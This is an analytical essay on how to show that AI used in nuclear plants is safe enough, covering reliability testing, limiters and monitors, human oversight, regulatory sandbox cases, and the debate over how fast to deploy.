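The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

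The 737 MAX supports part of her argument. Boeing's safety assessment made pilots responsible for correcting MCAS, but the company had not trained them on it or tested them with the alarms they would face. The accidents could easily have been labeled "pilot error". The NTSB quotes an FAA handbook that says the term has historically covered any accident in which a pilot's action or decision was a cause or contributing factor, which would include almost any accident where the crew could have done something differently.

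But the main American investigations did not put the blame on the pilots. The NTSB stressed that its report was about the gap between Boeing's assumptions and what crews faced, and that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. The House Transportation Committee examined Boeing and the FAA. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island had also looked beyond the operators' mistakes. Investigators can shift blame away from the operator if they ask why the designers expected the operator to succeed. This does not help the people who have already died, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

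Solo cruise flying could create a moral crumple zone of its own. The lone pilot would decide when to wake the other one, without detailed criteria. After an accident, anyone could say that the pilot should have called sooner, and the simulator results on early calls would seem to prove it. Airlines might also discourage calls without forbidding them, for example by asking pilots to explain each interrupted rest. In the European survey that AVweb reported, 69.1 per cent of pilots worried about negative consequences if they refused to extend a shift, even though that decision is also formally theirs. If the rules let the lone pilot call for help at any time, they would also need to bar anyone from penalising the pilot for calling.

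## What it takes to show that an AI system is safe enough

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct MCAS, with poor evidence that they could. A nuclear plant owner who wants to use AI must also show how far it can rely on the crew, as well as on the AI and the older equipment, because all three will share the work of keeping the plant safe.

Engineers often give conventional equipment a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. A shutdown system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would fail in about one of every 1,000 emergencies. There is no accepted way to calculate this number for an AI system.

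### Consequences and autonomy

How much the missing number matters depends on what the AI does. In their 2024 joint paper, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sort nuclear uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. The paper is not formal guidance, and each regulator will still decide for itself about any particular system.

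| | AI informs or advises people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one: a document assistant such as NIVA | Region two: the software that moved PUR-1's auxiliary rod from Idaho |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three: AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region four: AI that optimises control and protection |

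The examples in the bottom row are the regulators' own. NIVA and the Purdue test are not, but they seem to fit.

In region three, people have time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region four they don't, so either the AI has to work or something more dependable has to make up for its failure. An AI system can therefore move from one region to the other even if its software stays the same. For example, an AI that advises control-room operators might be in region three during an orderly shutdown, when the crew has time to look things up, and in region four two minutes into an accident.

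Even an AI system with no safety role can affect safety. The three regulators describe one that analyzes a plant's turbine maintenance data to find jobs that staff could do less often. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor does too, and the protection system has to work each time.

### Who takes over, and when does the AI get control back?

The three regulators also list what a plant owner should settle before people and AI share a task:

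- How much does the person need to know about the system?
- How do people monitor the AI's performance?
- How does the AI monitor itself?
- How does the person or the AI recognise that a person needs to intervene?
- How does control pass between the AI and the person?
- Once a person has taken over, when and how may the AI have control back?

The paper does not answer these questions, but accidents and trials elsewhere show why they matter. On the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, the captain gave control back to the automation while the fault was still unfixed. At Yokkaichi, the operators were not sure whether they were allowed to stop their new controller.

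The regulators add that giving a job to a machine usually gives a person the new job of monitoring it. Owners should design the person's job as carefully as the machine's, especially since nobody yet has a reliable way to identify an AI system's faults.

### Why there is no accepted failure probability

According to the three regulators, no method existed in 2024 to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. Little seems to have changed by 2026. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It calls the difficulties of specifying and testing AI "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest uses.

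British regulators expect two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. The developers must show that they worked to a high standard at every stage, and independent assessors must examine the finished product. Both are easier to provide for conventional software, because an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out.

Nobody can do this with a trained neural network. Its training data in effect serve as its specification, and they may not match what the designers wanted. Following good development practices also gives less assurance, because it doesn't reveal what the model has learned. Much more of the evidence therefore has to come from testing.

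### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The owner wants to show that p is below some limit L. If p were really L or higher, the chance of passing all n tests would be at most (1 − L)ⁿ. To make the claim with confidence C, the owner needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

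(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − L) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − L)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the owner needs 2,995 tests without a failure.

| Claim about the probability of failure on demand | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
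| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of tests the system must pass without a failure is roughly three divided by the claimed limit on its probability of failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 tests. A system that fails more often than the limit would pass them all no more than one time in 20. If the test plan allowed one failure, the owner would need just over 4,700 tests to support the same claim.

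Running this many tests would be slow but possible. If each test took an hour on a simulator, 2,995 tests would take about four months of continuous running, and 29,956 would take nearly three and a half years. Using several simulators at once would shorten that time.

Someone also has to decide whether the system passed each test. This may be easy for a controller, because a computer can check whether the water level stayed within its limits. But an expert may have to read every answer an adviser gives. At ten minutes per answer, the review would take about 500 hours for the 1 in 1,000 claim and 5,000 hours for the 1 in 10,000 claim. Adelard doubts that manual review is practical on a large scale.

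### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests resemble the demands the system will meet in service and occur in the same proportions. Suppose 1 per cent of real demands involve a kind of fault that the tests leave out and the AI always gets wrong. The AI could pass all 2,995 tests and still fail once in every 100 real demands, ten times as often as the owner claims.

Developers often split one set of records into a part for training and a part for testing. Adelard points out that such a test cannot reveal problems with the records as a whole. If the records contain no stuck valves, for example, the test cannot show how the system handles one. This is a realistic worry for nuclear plants, whose records contain few faults.

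The tests must also be independent. If an engineer writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 small variations of each, the resulting 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. Passing 100 such tests shows only that the probability of failure is below about 3 per cent.

Testers of conventional software can often run fewer tests by concentrating on the boundaries. If a shutdown rule works just below and just above its pressure limit, an engineer who has read the code can be fairly sure that it works elsewhere. This doesn't hold for many AI models, which can make mistakes far from any obvious boundary. Testing every input is also impossible, since fifty sensors with only ten possible readings each would have 10⁵⁰ combinations. Testers can use a random sample instead, but only if it is representative.

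Finally, the count requires agreement on what a failure is. Owners tend to want AI for tasks where the right answer is hard to write down in advance. If an AI adviser recommends a safe but slow way to cool the reactor, one expert might pass it and another might not, so the estimated probability of failure would depend on which expert judged it.

### Why retraining resets the count

The 2,995 successful tests are evidence about one model in one set of conditions. Retraining can change the model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the retrained model is a new system with an unknown probability of failure. According to Adelard, even training on the same data in a different order can significantly change the result.

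Some of the old evidence might still be useful if the owner could show that the two models rarely disagree. Let d be the fraction of demands on which they give different outputs. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where they differ, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

Suppose the old model passed its 2,995 tests, and the two models then gave identical outputs on another 2,995 independent and representative demands. The owner could claim that the old model's probability of failure and the probability that the two models' outputs differ are both below 1 in 1,000, each with 95 per cent confidence. The new model's probability of failure would therefore be below 1 in 500, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The comparison would take little effort because a computer can check whether the outputs match without being given the right answers.

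This works only if retraining changes very little. An owner who retrains a model because it performs badly wants its outputs to change, and experts would have to examine the differences.

The count can go out of date even if the owner doesn't change the model. Sensors age and crews change how they run the plant, so conditions may arise that were rare or absent in the model's tests. A model that keeps learning in service never has a fixed version to test. Adelard considers such systems acceptable only where the plant can tolerate anything they might do.

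### Four levels of autonomy

When nobody can establish how reliable an AI component is, the owner can try to show that the plant stays safe even if the component fails. The difficulty depends largely on what the AI is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy. The examples in the last column are not Adelard's.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information that people interpret | NIVA |
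| Advice | Suggests actions, which a person must accept | An assistant that recommends a procedure |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, while a person can intervene | The two-valve controller at Yokkaichi |
| Full autonomy | Plans long sequences of actions across several systems | AI that runs a whole reactor |

Adelard recommends developing ways to assess the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. With present methods, Adelard would probably restrict fully autonomous AI to uses where it could do no harm, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

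### A controller that cannot do much harm

A controller is a good candidate for this approach because engineers can limit its commands with conventional equipment. Suppose an AI system adjusts the flow of feedwater to a steam generator. The water level is normally at 50 per cent of its range. An alarm sounds at 40 per cent, and the protection system shuts the reactor down at 25 per cent. If the feedwater stopped, the level would fall by 30 per cent of its range every minute. These figures are illustrative.

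With full control of the valve, the AI could close it and bring the level to the shutdown point in 50 seconds. The owner installs a limiter, a simple conventional device that keeps the flow within 5 per cent of the amount needed to hold the level steady. The AI's worst possible command now makes the level fall by only 1.5 per cent a minute. The alarm sounds after about 7 minutes, which leaves the crew about 10 minutes to switch the AI off. If nobody does, the protection system shuts the reactor down at about 17 minutes.

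Engineers can make this calculation without knowing how the model works. They need to show that the limiter and the protection system are reliable, and they have established ways to do that. The limiter needs a sensor separate from the AI's. If the AI controls several valves, engineers must also check every combination of permitted settings, because two settings that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

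As with the column at Yokkaichi, the number of shutdowns that the AI causes still matters:

accident rate = shutdowns caused by the AI per year × probability that protection fails

Suppose the owner wants fewer than one accident in 100,000 years from this cause, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The AI must then cause no more than one shutdown every ten years. As with the tests, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 years of operation without such a shutdown, or three years at ten similar plants. With no protection system, showing the accident rate directly would take about 300,000 years. Conventional equipment can therefore reduce the evidence needed about the AI to an amount an industry could collect.

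Adelard observes that a limiter strict enough to make any output safe would also make a random number generator safe. British law requires a plant owner to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner must also show that the AI is better than a simpler alternative. Tight limits make this harder, because a controller that must stay close to the conventional setting can't find a much better one further away.

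### An adviser that can reach every control

Limiting the harm that an adviser can do is harder. The three regulators use an AI adviser in a control room as an example. No standard covers it specifically, so they would expect the owner to start from existing standards for control rooms and safety software, look for gaps, and fill them with other safeguards.

Suppose an AI adviser reads the plant's instruments and recommends a procedure when something goes wrong. The owner could connect it through a one-way link so that it cannot operate anything. The owner could also restrict it to the plant's approved written procedures and use conventional software to block any procedure whose starting conditions the plant does not meet. The crew would keep its original displays and alarms, and the AI's advice would appear separately, clearly labeled.

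These measures would prevent absurd advice, but not plausible advice that is wrong. When pressure is falling, three procedures might all be permissible, but only one might deal with the leak. Conventional software cannot tell which one is correct. If it could, the owner would not need the AI. The AI might also recommend the correct procedure too late.

An interlock could protect against the worst results, for example by preventing anyone from reducing emergency cooling while instruments show that the water in the core is close to boiling. That would have blocked the operators' crucial mistake at Three Mile Island, and it would block the same mistake if it came from an AI adviser. But every interlock also limits how the crew can respond to an accident that the designers did not foresee.

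An adviser can be harder to make safe than a controller, even though it has less autonomy. The feedwater controller can only move one valve by a small amount, but a person who follows bad advice can use every control in the room. Unless the plant can withstand any mistake the crew might make, the safety claim for an adviser has to rest partly on the crew's ability to reject bad advice.

### Monitoring the AI

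An owner can also add equipment that watches for signs of trouble in the AI. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in conditions for which its developers designed it.
- A health monitor looks for signs inside the model that it is uncertain or under strain.
- A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs and keeps them within safe bounds.

For the feedwater controller, an environment monitor might check that the reactor is at steady power and that the level sensors agree. A health monitor might change the readings very slightly and check whether the AI's command changes a lot. The limiter is a behaviour monitor.

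The normal operating range should lie inside both the larger region where the plant is safe and the larger region where the AI is known to work well. A plant can be in one region but not the other. The feedwater controller might perform badly at low power without endangering anything, or work perfectly while a separate fault made the plant unsafe. The monitors should respond in either case.

Behaviour monitors are the most dependable of the three, at least where simple limits are enough. For complicated inputs such as video, checking whether the conditions are familiar may require another learned model, which is just as hard to assess as the original. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such checks. Health monitors have a similar weakness because they usually depend on the AI's own calculations, and a 90 per cent confidence score does not necessarily mean that the AI is right nine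 times out of ten.

Every monitor also needs a fallback for when it detects a problem. Shutting down may be enough. If the task must continue, a person will probably have to take over, because the owner would have used a conventional system instead of AI if one worked well.

### How much credit can the crew have?

Adelard names three main factors that determine how much human oversight an AI system needs and what form it can take: how serious a failure would be, how much autonomy the AI has, and how well the interface lets people investigate what it is doing. Supervision counts as a safeguard only if the operator can recognise when to intervene and then bring the plant to a safe state in time, which these factors do not establish.

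Operators also need to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, an ability the crew at Yokkaichi may gradually lose. They need an interface that lets them question a result, correct it or return to an earlier setting. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", which is much the same as Elish's moral crumple zone.

Supervision can be rather unreliable even when each step in it is fairly reliable. If a crew notices 90 per cent of the AI's errors, understands 90 per cent of those it notices, and acts in time on 90 per cent of those it understands, it stops only 73 per cent of all the errors.

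The testing formula gives an idea of how much credit an owner could justify. To show that a crew misses fewer than 1 in 10 pieces of bad advice, the owner would need 29 independent simulator runs in which the AI gave bad advice and the crew rejected it every time. But crews would soon become suspicious if the advice were always bad. If only one run in ten contained bad advice, the owner would need 290 runs, which would take nearly 15 working weeks at two hours each.

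To show that the crew missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors, the same method would need almost 30,000 runs, which would take nearly 29 years of 40-hour weeks. If the tests go well, an owner can therefore realistically claim that supervision catches about nine errors in ten, but not 999 in 1,000. Even the smaller claim would apply only to the kinds of error tested. Crews may be good at rejecting advice that contradicts a gauge but poor at noticing that the AI has left something out.

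Methods for assessing people and AI as a team are still at an early stage. Adelard calls for research into what operators need, besides explanations from the AI, to detect its errors, and into the skills and attitudes they should have. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) recommends clearly defining the roles of the person and the AI, limiting what each may decide, and specifying when the person must step in. This is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't specify how a team should perform to pass a test.

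### What British regulators tried out in 2026

*Regulatory sandboxing* describes a seven-month project, which followed a smaller pilot in 2023, in which regulators and companies discussed how to justify real proposals for AI. They looked at two broad uses, inspecting welds and handling radioactive waste. They organised the discussion of each use around a mock safety case with three claims: that the requirements are clear enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will go on meeting them.

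Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed using AI to check X-ray-style images of welds. One AI component would separate images with defects from clear ones, and another would identify which defects needed action. A qualified radiographer would examine all the images with serious defects but only a sample of those the AI had cleared.

The target, which is the current industry standard, is to detect 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula, a developer could show this by testing the AI on 29 defective welds, provided it found every one. The target is achievable partly because it is far less demanding than a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

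However, the radiographer mainly checks the wrong images. Suppose 100 welds in a batch of 10,000 have serious defects, and the AI finds 90 but clears the other ten. If the radiographer examines a random 5 per cent of the cleared images, the chance of the sample including at least one of the ten is about 40 per cent. A human inspector who met the same standard could also miss ten, so the AI may be no worse than present practice. But checking the sample would do little to improve on that.

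The developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects, although most welds are sound. Their tests therefore cannot show how often the AI would mistake a sound weld for a defective one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that good manufacturing leaves few defects to train on, and that developers may need artificial examples or data from other uses.

The waste proposals came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites. In one, AI would analyse video of falling drops of radioactive sludge, estimate how runny the sludge was, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. If the AI were right about 80 per cent of drops, and its errors were independent, it would succeed in about 90 per cent of sets. But the drops may come from the same batch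 and be filmed by the same camera, so the errors could easily coincide. The developers had not yet collected the training data.

Another system would help separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive material by visually identifying particular items. Staff now do the separation by hand and, according to the companies, have put nothing in the wrong category. The AI detects about 80 per cent of the items. A conventional gamma-ray detector would check the radioactivity of the items the AI picks out.

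That is a good example of a conventional safeguard, but as described it checks only what the AI has found. The owner could send anything unidentified to the stricter category, so that a miss would waste storage space but not put radioactive material in the wrong place. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automatic sorting could save more than £400 million, though the saving would be smaller if the AI missed many items.

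The Office for Nuclear Regulation found no fundamental reason why proposals to use AI would be incompatible with existing rules. British nuclear law, like the Health and Safety at Work Act, mostly sets goals, so a company can propose using AI without waiting for a new regulation.

The finding rests on limited information, is not a formal regulatory position, and leaves open whether any finished system would be safe enough. It also covers only models that do a single task, learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. None of them would run a reactor or advise a crew during an accident. It is unsurprising that the rules did not exclude these proposals, because rules that set general goals can accommodate almost any technology.

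### How confident should regulators be?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation is more optimistic than Adelard, the consultants it hired. It reports "indications" that designing the whole system suitably may make it possible to show adequate safety in some applications. Adelard also thinks that owners may be able to justify some uses by relying on the wider system, but puts more emphasis on how much they would lose by restricting the AI tightly enough to do so. The three regulators had already recommended this system-wide approach in 2024, but warned that for some uses the consequences of failure might be too serious to justify AI.

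The sandbox and Adelard differ partly because the sandbox dealt with narrow systems whose answers people could often check, while Adelard considered everything from document search to full autonomy. The sandbox was also explicitly meant to speed up the use of AI, and its participants were companies that wanted to use it. That is a reason to give the details of its examples more weight than its general optimism.

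Adelard and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also differ over updates. Adelard expects that any change to the training data or method will probably require the owner to revalidate the whole model. ONR says that not every change requires this, and wants owners to assess how much each one matters. The two positions don't conflict when the change is to a screen or a cable. For a retrained model, Adelard's position is safer unless the owner has compared the old and new versions on enough representative cases.

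Disagreement is sharper about what the AI should tell its users. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says that clear explanations and visible levels of uncertainty help people trust a system appropriately. Adelard says that current AI cannot give a meaningful explanation of its outputs, and that operators should not rely on its confidence scores. An owner could test the scores by counting how many of the answers the AI gave with 90 per cent confidence were right. But a good result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and operators most need to know how uncertain the AI is when conditions are unfamiliar.

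## How fast to deploy: the cases compared and the arguments on each side

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often an AI component will fail, so plant owners and regulators have to decide without that estimate how fast to deploy AI. The cases so far show how fast they have deployed it and what evidence they asked for.

| Case | What the operator stopped doing | Can a person intervene in time? | Evidence demanded | Time from proposal to use |
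|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant (NIVA) | Some searching of the archive | Yes, usually with hours or days to spare | A six-month pilot, with no published accuracy figures | About 1 year |
| Fault monitors | Some comparing of readings to spot slow drift | Yes, if staff still believe the warnings | Trial operation, with no published pass mark | Unclear; some are still on trial |
| NuScale's crew of three | Watching one reactor each; the technical advisor's independent check | Yes, with up to 72 hours in the accidents analysed | Safety analysis, six simulator runs and NRC review | 5 years 8 months to approval; no plant yet |
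| Remote control at Purdue | Moving a rod by hand during steady running | Yes, because the rod is weak and the protection system is separate | Existing safety controls left in place; no new licence mentioned | 14 years from the start of the digital upgrade to one test |
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Setting two valves by hand | Yes, because the process is slow | Simulator, past data, settings typed in by operators, 35-day trial | 2 years 7 months |
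| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Nothing; pilots gained the job of correcting it | Only within seconds | Simulator tests without the alarms | About 1 year from its 2016 extension to certification |
| One pilot in cruise | The second pilot's watching and checking | Not always | Proof that one pilot is as safe as two | No approval yet; decision due 8 to 11 years after the applications |

The deployment times are measured from different starting points, and seven cases are too few for statistics. Still, the two AI systems that went into daily use quickly, NIVA and the Yokkaichi controller, both left the older protections in place. Their mistakes usually had minor consequences, and no regulator seems to have had to approve them. NuScale and the aircraft manufacturers wanted to reduce crew sizes and needed permission. Neither proposal depended on AI when it was made. So far, the pace has depended more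 on whom the company had to convince than on whether the software learns.

MCAS doesn't fit this pattern. It went into service quickly even though its safety depended on a person acting within seconds, and a regulator approved it. Formal approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the assumption a system's safety depends on.

For the AI systems in daily use, nobody has published a test of how well operators do the job without them after relying on them for a year or more.

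### The case for going slowly

Some people want to keep AI out altogether. The AI Now Institute wants a ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, and the pilots' union ALPA opposes smaller crews in any form. A more common position is to deploy AI in steps. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the report on a 2023 British exercise, recommends phasing in any AI system whose failure could affect safety. In the exercise, regulators and companies spent eight months on two hypothetical uses: AI that helps find defects in plant structures, and a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed box.

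The argument for slow deployment has five premises:

1. Methods for showing that AI is safe lag behind the AI itself.
2. Models change faster than plants can get them re-approved.
3. Operators lose skills without anybody noticing.
4. If many plants use one model, it can fail in all of them at once.
5. Regulators do not have enough staff who understand AI.

If these are true, companies should not give AI work that affects safety until assurance has caught up.

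The lag in methods is real. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, divides the work into three overlapping phases. The first, finding the gaps, should take one to two years. The second, dealing with the first real systems in uses with little effect on safety, should take one to five. The last covers more complex systems, including AI in control rooms, at three to ten years. In March 2026 Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase. The original route map dates from 2021, so unless its timetable was different, a phase meant to last at most two years is still in its early stages after about five.

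This lag matters less if the safety case does not rely on the AI. The sandbox participants suggested that, where failure would be serious, the owner should assume the AI has failed (a failure probability of 1) and show that the plant is safe anyway. An owner who can do that does not need to wait for better assessment methods. Adelard also expects the industry to learn how to assess harder systems through experience with simple, less critical ones, so waiting would not produce those methods. The lag is a good reason to hold back AI when nothing else can contain its failures.

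That reason is especially good when the failures are hard to detect. Adelard rates an AI component with a minor effect on safety as low risk if its failures are detectable and medium risk if they are not. For a component with a significant effect, the ratings are medium and high. Adelard counts plausible but wrong answers among the undetectable failures. It generally puts AI advisers in its low-risk group, but warns that one could be high-risk if it might mislead operators about critical decisions.

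Purdue's licence amendment for digital controls took 26 months from application to approval. Idaho National Laboratory tested a model from May 2024, and within two years its successors got right a figure that it had got wrong. A model that entered a review as long as Purdue's could easily be out of date by the end. The ONR and Environment Agency report recommends locking the algorithm and controlling every modification. That suits an industry that runs the same equipment for decades, and a plant has no duty to install each new model.

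However, the plant keeps changing even when the model is frozen. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, guidance that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in September 2025, gives the example of a model that sorts condition reports. As staff retire, their successors write reports differently, and the model may start to misclassify them. A cloud company may also withdraw the approved version of a model that it rents to an owner, so owners can secure a contractual right to keep a version for as long as the approval lasts.

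The worry that operators will lose skills is well founded, though there is little direct evidence. Adelard lists loss of skills as a concern even for AI systems with almost no direct effect on safety. But slow deployment does not prevent it. An operator who has relied on an AI adviser for five years will be just as out of practice whether the owner took one year or ten to install it. Delay helps only if the owner uses the time to test crews before the adviser is installed, so that a later decline can be detected.

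Plants that share an AI model also share its blind spots, so the number of plants using a model is a risk separate from the model's quality. NIVA is already available to plants across the American fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 plants use AI advisers and that each model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious blind spot. On average, one plant will be affected, whether the plants use 50 independent models or share one. But the chance that ten or more plants are affected at the same time is about 1 in 20 million with independent models, compared with a 1 in 50 chance that all 50 are affected with a shared model.

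Sharing a model also has advantages. If one plant finds the blind spot, the supplier can correct it at every plant, whereas the lesson of Davis-Besse was not passed on in time for Three Mile Island. The IAEA also notes that a single plant is unlikely to have enough data for some uses of AI, so plants may have to pool their data. The sensible precaution is to install a new model, or a new version of an old one, at a few plants first. This premise justifies a slow spread across the fleet better than the others do.

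The shortage of qualified regulators is the premise with the most recent evidence. Adelard lists scarce experts among the likely obstacles, and the sandbox participants expected that AI expertise would at first have to come from outside the nuclear sector. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports above-normal attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told a congressional hearing in May that the most experienced people had left and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

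Those people knew reactors, and a newly hired data scientist can't replace that knowledge. But waiting makes sense only if the regulator is catching up. If the NRC keeps shrinking, a plant owner who waits three years may face a reviewer who knows less than today's.

### What waiting costs

People who want faster deployment argue first that delay can be unsafe. In the sandbox's robot example, technicians now handle the radioactive material themselves, and a robot would reduce their exposure. In the other example, human inspectors find only about 90 per cent of defects. The IAEA rightly advises owners always to weigh the risk of using AI against the risk of what they do now, since a familiar method is not necessarily safe.

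The benefit still needs to be estimated for each case. Suppose 20 technicians each receive 5 millisieverts of radiation a year (natural sources give most people 2 or 3), and a robot would cut that to 1. A three-year delay would expose them to an extra 240 millisieverts in total. The International Commission on Radiological Protection puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5 per cent per sievert, so the delay would carry about a 1 in 80 chance of one extra death. That risk is worth avoiding, but avoiding it would not justify using a robot that might break the box open. The sandbox participants thought the main change needed for an autonomous robot was a container that could withstand the hardest blow the robot's arm could deliver.

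None of the AI systems in the table has a published, measured gain in safety. NIVA's makers claim faster access to information, and the Yokkaichi figures measure steam use. The argument that delaying deployment loses safety benefits may be correct, but its supporters have not yet collected the evidence for it.

The retirement of experienced staff is a more pressing reason to start soon. Atomic Canyon reports that a senior vice president at Constellation, which owns 26 reactors, hopes AI tools like NIVA will help transfer knowledge. ENEOS Materials gave a similar reason for its controller. Experienced staff are also the people best able to tell when an assistant is wrong. If an owner waits ten years to test one, everyone who could do the work without it may have left.

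Slow approval can also keep old equipment and old designs in use, as Purdue's copy of its 1962 reactor controls showed. Fingleton (2025), who led an independent taskforce for the British prime minister, explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* why a regulator might prefer this. He argues that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success". People will blame a regulator for approving a bad system but will hardly notice if a good one never arrives. This is a serious point, but it applies to all new equipment, and a plant with worn-out controls could replace most of them with conventional digital ones.

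The argument from cost is similar. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames regulation for much of the decline. Faster deployment of AI in control rooms would not fix any of the five main problems he identifies, which are fragmented oversight, disproportionate decisions, flawed legislation, indecisive government and weak incentives in industry. He also recommends making the most of AI "as a tool for safety experts".

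Finally, if approval takes years, staff who find a chatbot useful may start using one anyway, perhaps on their own phones. The sandbox report uses the phrase "creeping use of AI" in one of its headings. Direct evidence from nuclear plants is scarce because unofficial use is hard to count. Even the NRC's official inventory gives little idea of what its own staff use. It has four entries, but they cover many separate uses, most still at a pilot stage, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Plant owners would do well to approve harmless tools quickly and keep a register of them. Staff would then have less reason to hide what they use, and reviewers would have more time for systems that could do damage.

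### Governments set the pace

In the United States, most of the pressure is towards speed. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, set the NRC's November 2026 deadline for rewriting its regulations. The order, published by the White House as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also requires the agency to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including no more than 18 months for an application to build and run a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps what it can recover, so a review that overruns will cost the agency money. According to *Executive Order 14300* (2025), a summary on an Oklahoma government website, the NRC must also cut staff, create a fast route for small reactors and microreactors, and decide within a year whether an existing reactor may keep running.

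The NRC has moved quickly. It renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months, a record for that kind of review, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters it was carrying out "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years", according to Power Magazine. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the agency proposed broad changes to its licensing and oversight rules in September 2026. A separate rule, now final, lets commercial applicants reuse test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, questioned whether the rule would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement.

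The order is not about AI, but its deadlines also cover licence amendments, which an owner would probably need for an AI controller. A deadline need not be harmful. The NRC decided on NuScale's request for a crew of three in less than a year, and most of the five years and eight months went on earlier proposals, design and testing. With AI too, collecting the evidence should be the slow part, and it should happen before the deadline starts to run. The danger is that an agency short of experts and close to its deadline will accept an application with gaps. It would help if the new rules let reviewers reject an incomplete application at the start and pause the deadline while they wait for missing evidence.

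The NRC has been more cautious about its own use of AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop in March that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back". By June she was reporting that AI had shortened licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency will publish a revised AI strategy within months. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency will judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information sooner, not by how many tools it has installed. Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, also said the agency had to build expertise now in what licensees' AI does and how it could fail. That expertise matters more to the pace of deployment in plants than the agency's own use of AI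 does, because a reviewer who finds documents faster still needs to know what to look for.

In Britain, Fingleton recommends that a single commission make the final decision on major nuclear projects, and wants the government to define how much risk is tolerable. He says the aim is not to weaken safety, and he expects simpler processes to improve it. He also wants the safety case to return to its original purpose as a document for the plant owner's own use, rather than a paper exercise for the regulator. That purpose is hard to reconcile with heavy use of AI to write safety cases, and it supports the AI Now Institute's point that preparing them is valuable.

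The European Union's AI Act pushes in the opposite direction, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The Act treats as high-risk any AI that serves as a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including electricity supply. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, ignoring or reversing their output, and stopping them. The article also mentions automation bias. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, which would have answered the question that worried the operators at Yokkaichi. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

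The Act covers only some of the AI used in energy plants. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and excludes those needed only for the infrastructure to function. AI that warns of a dangerous fault in a power station would probably count, but a document assistant would not, and a controller that only saves fuel might not. Chemical works are not on the Act's list of infrastructure, although separate rules for AI in regulated products may cover some of their equipment. A legal requirement for a stop button also can't guarantee that the operator will know when to press it.

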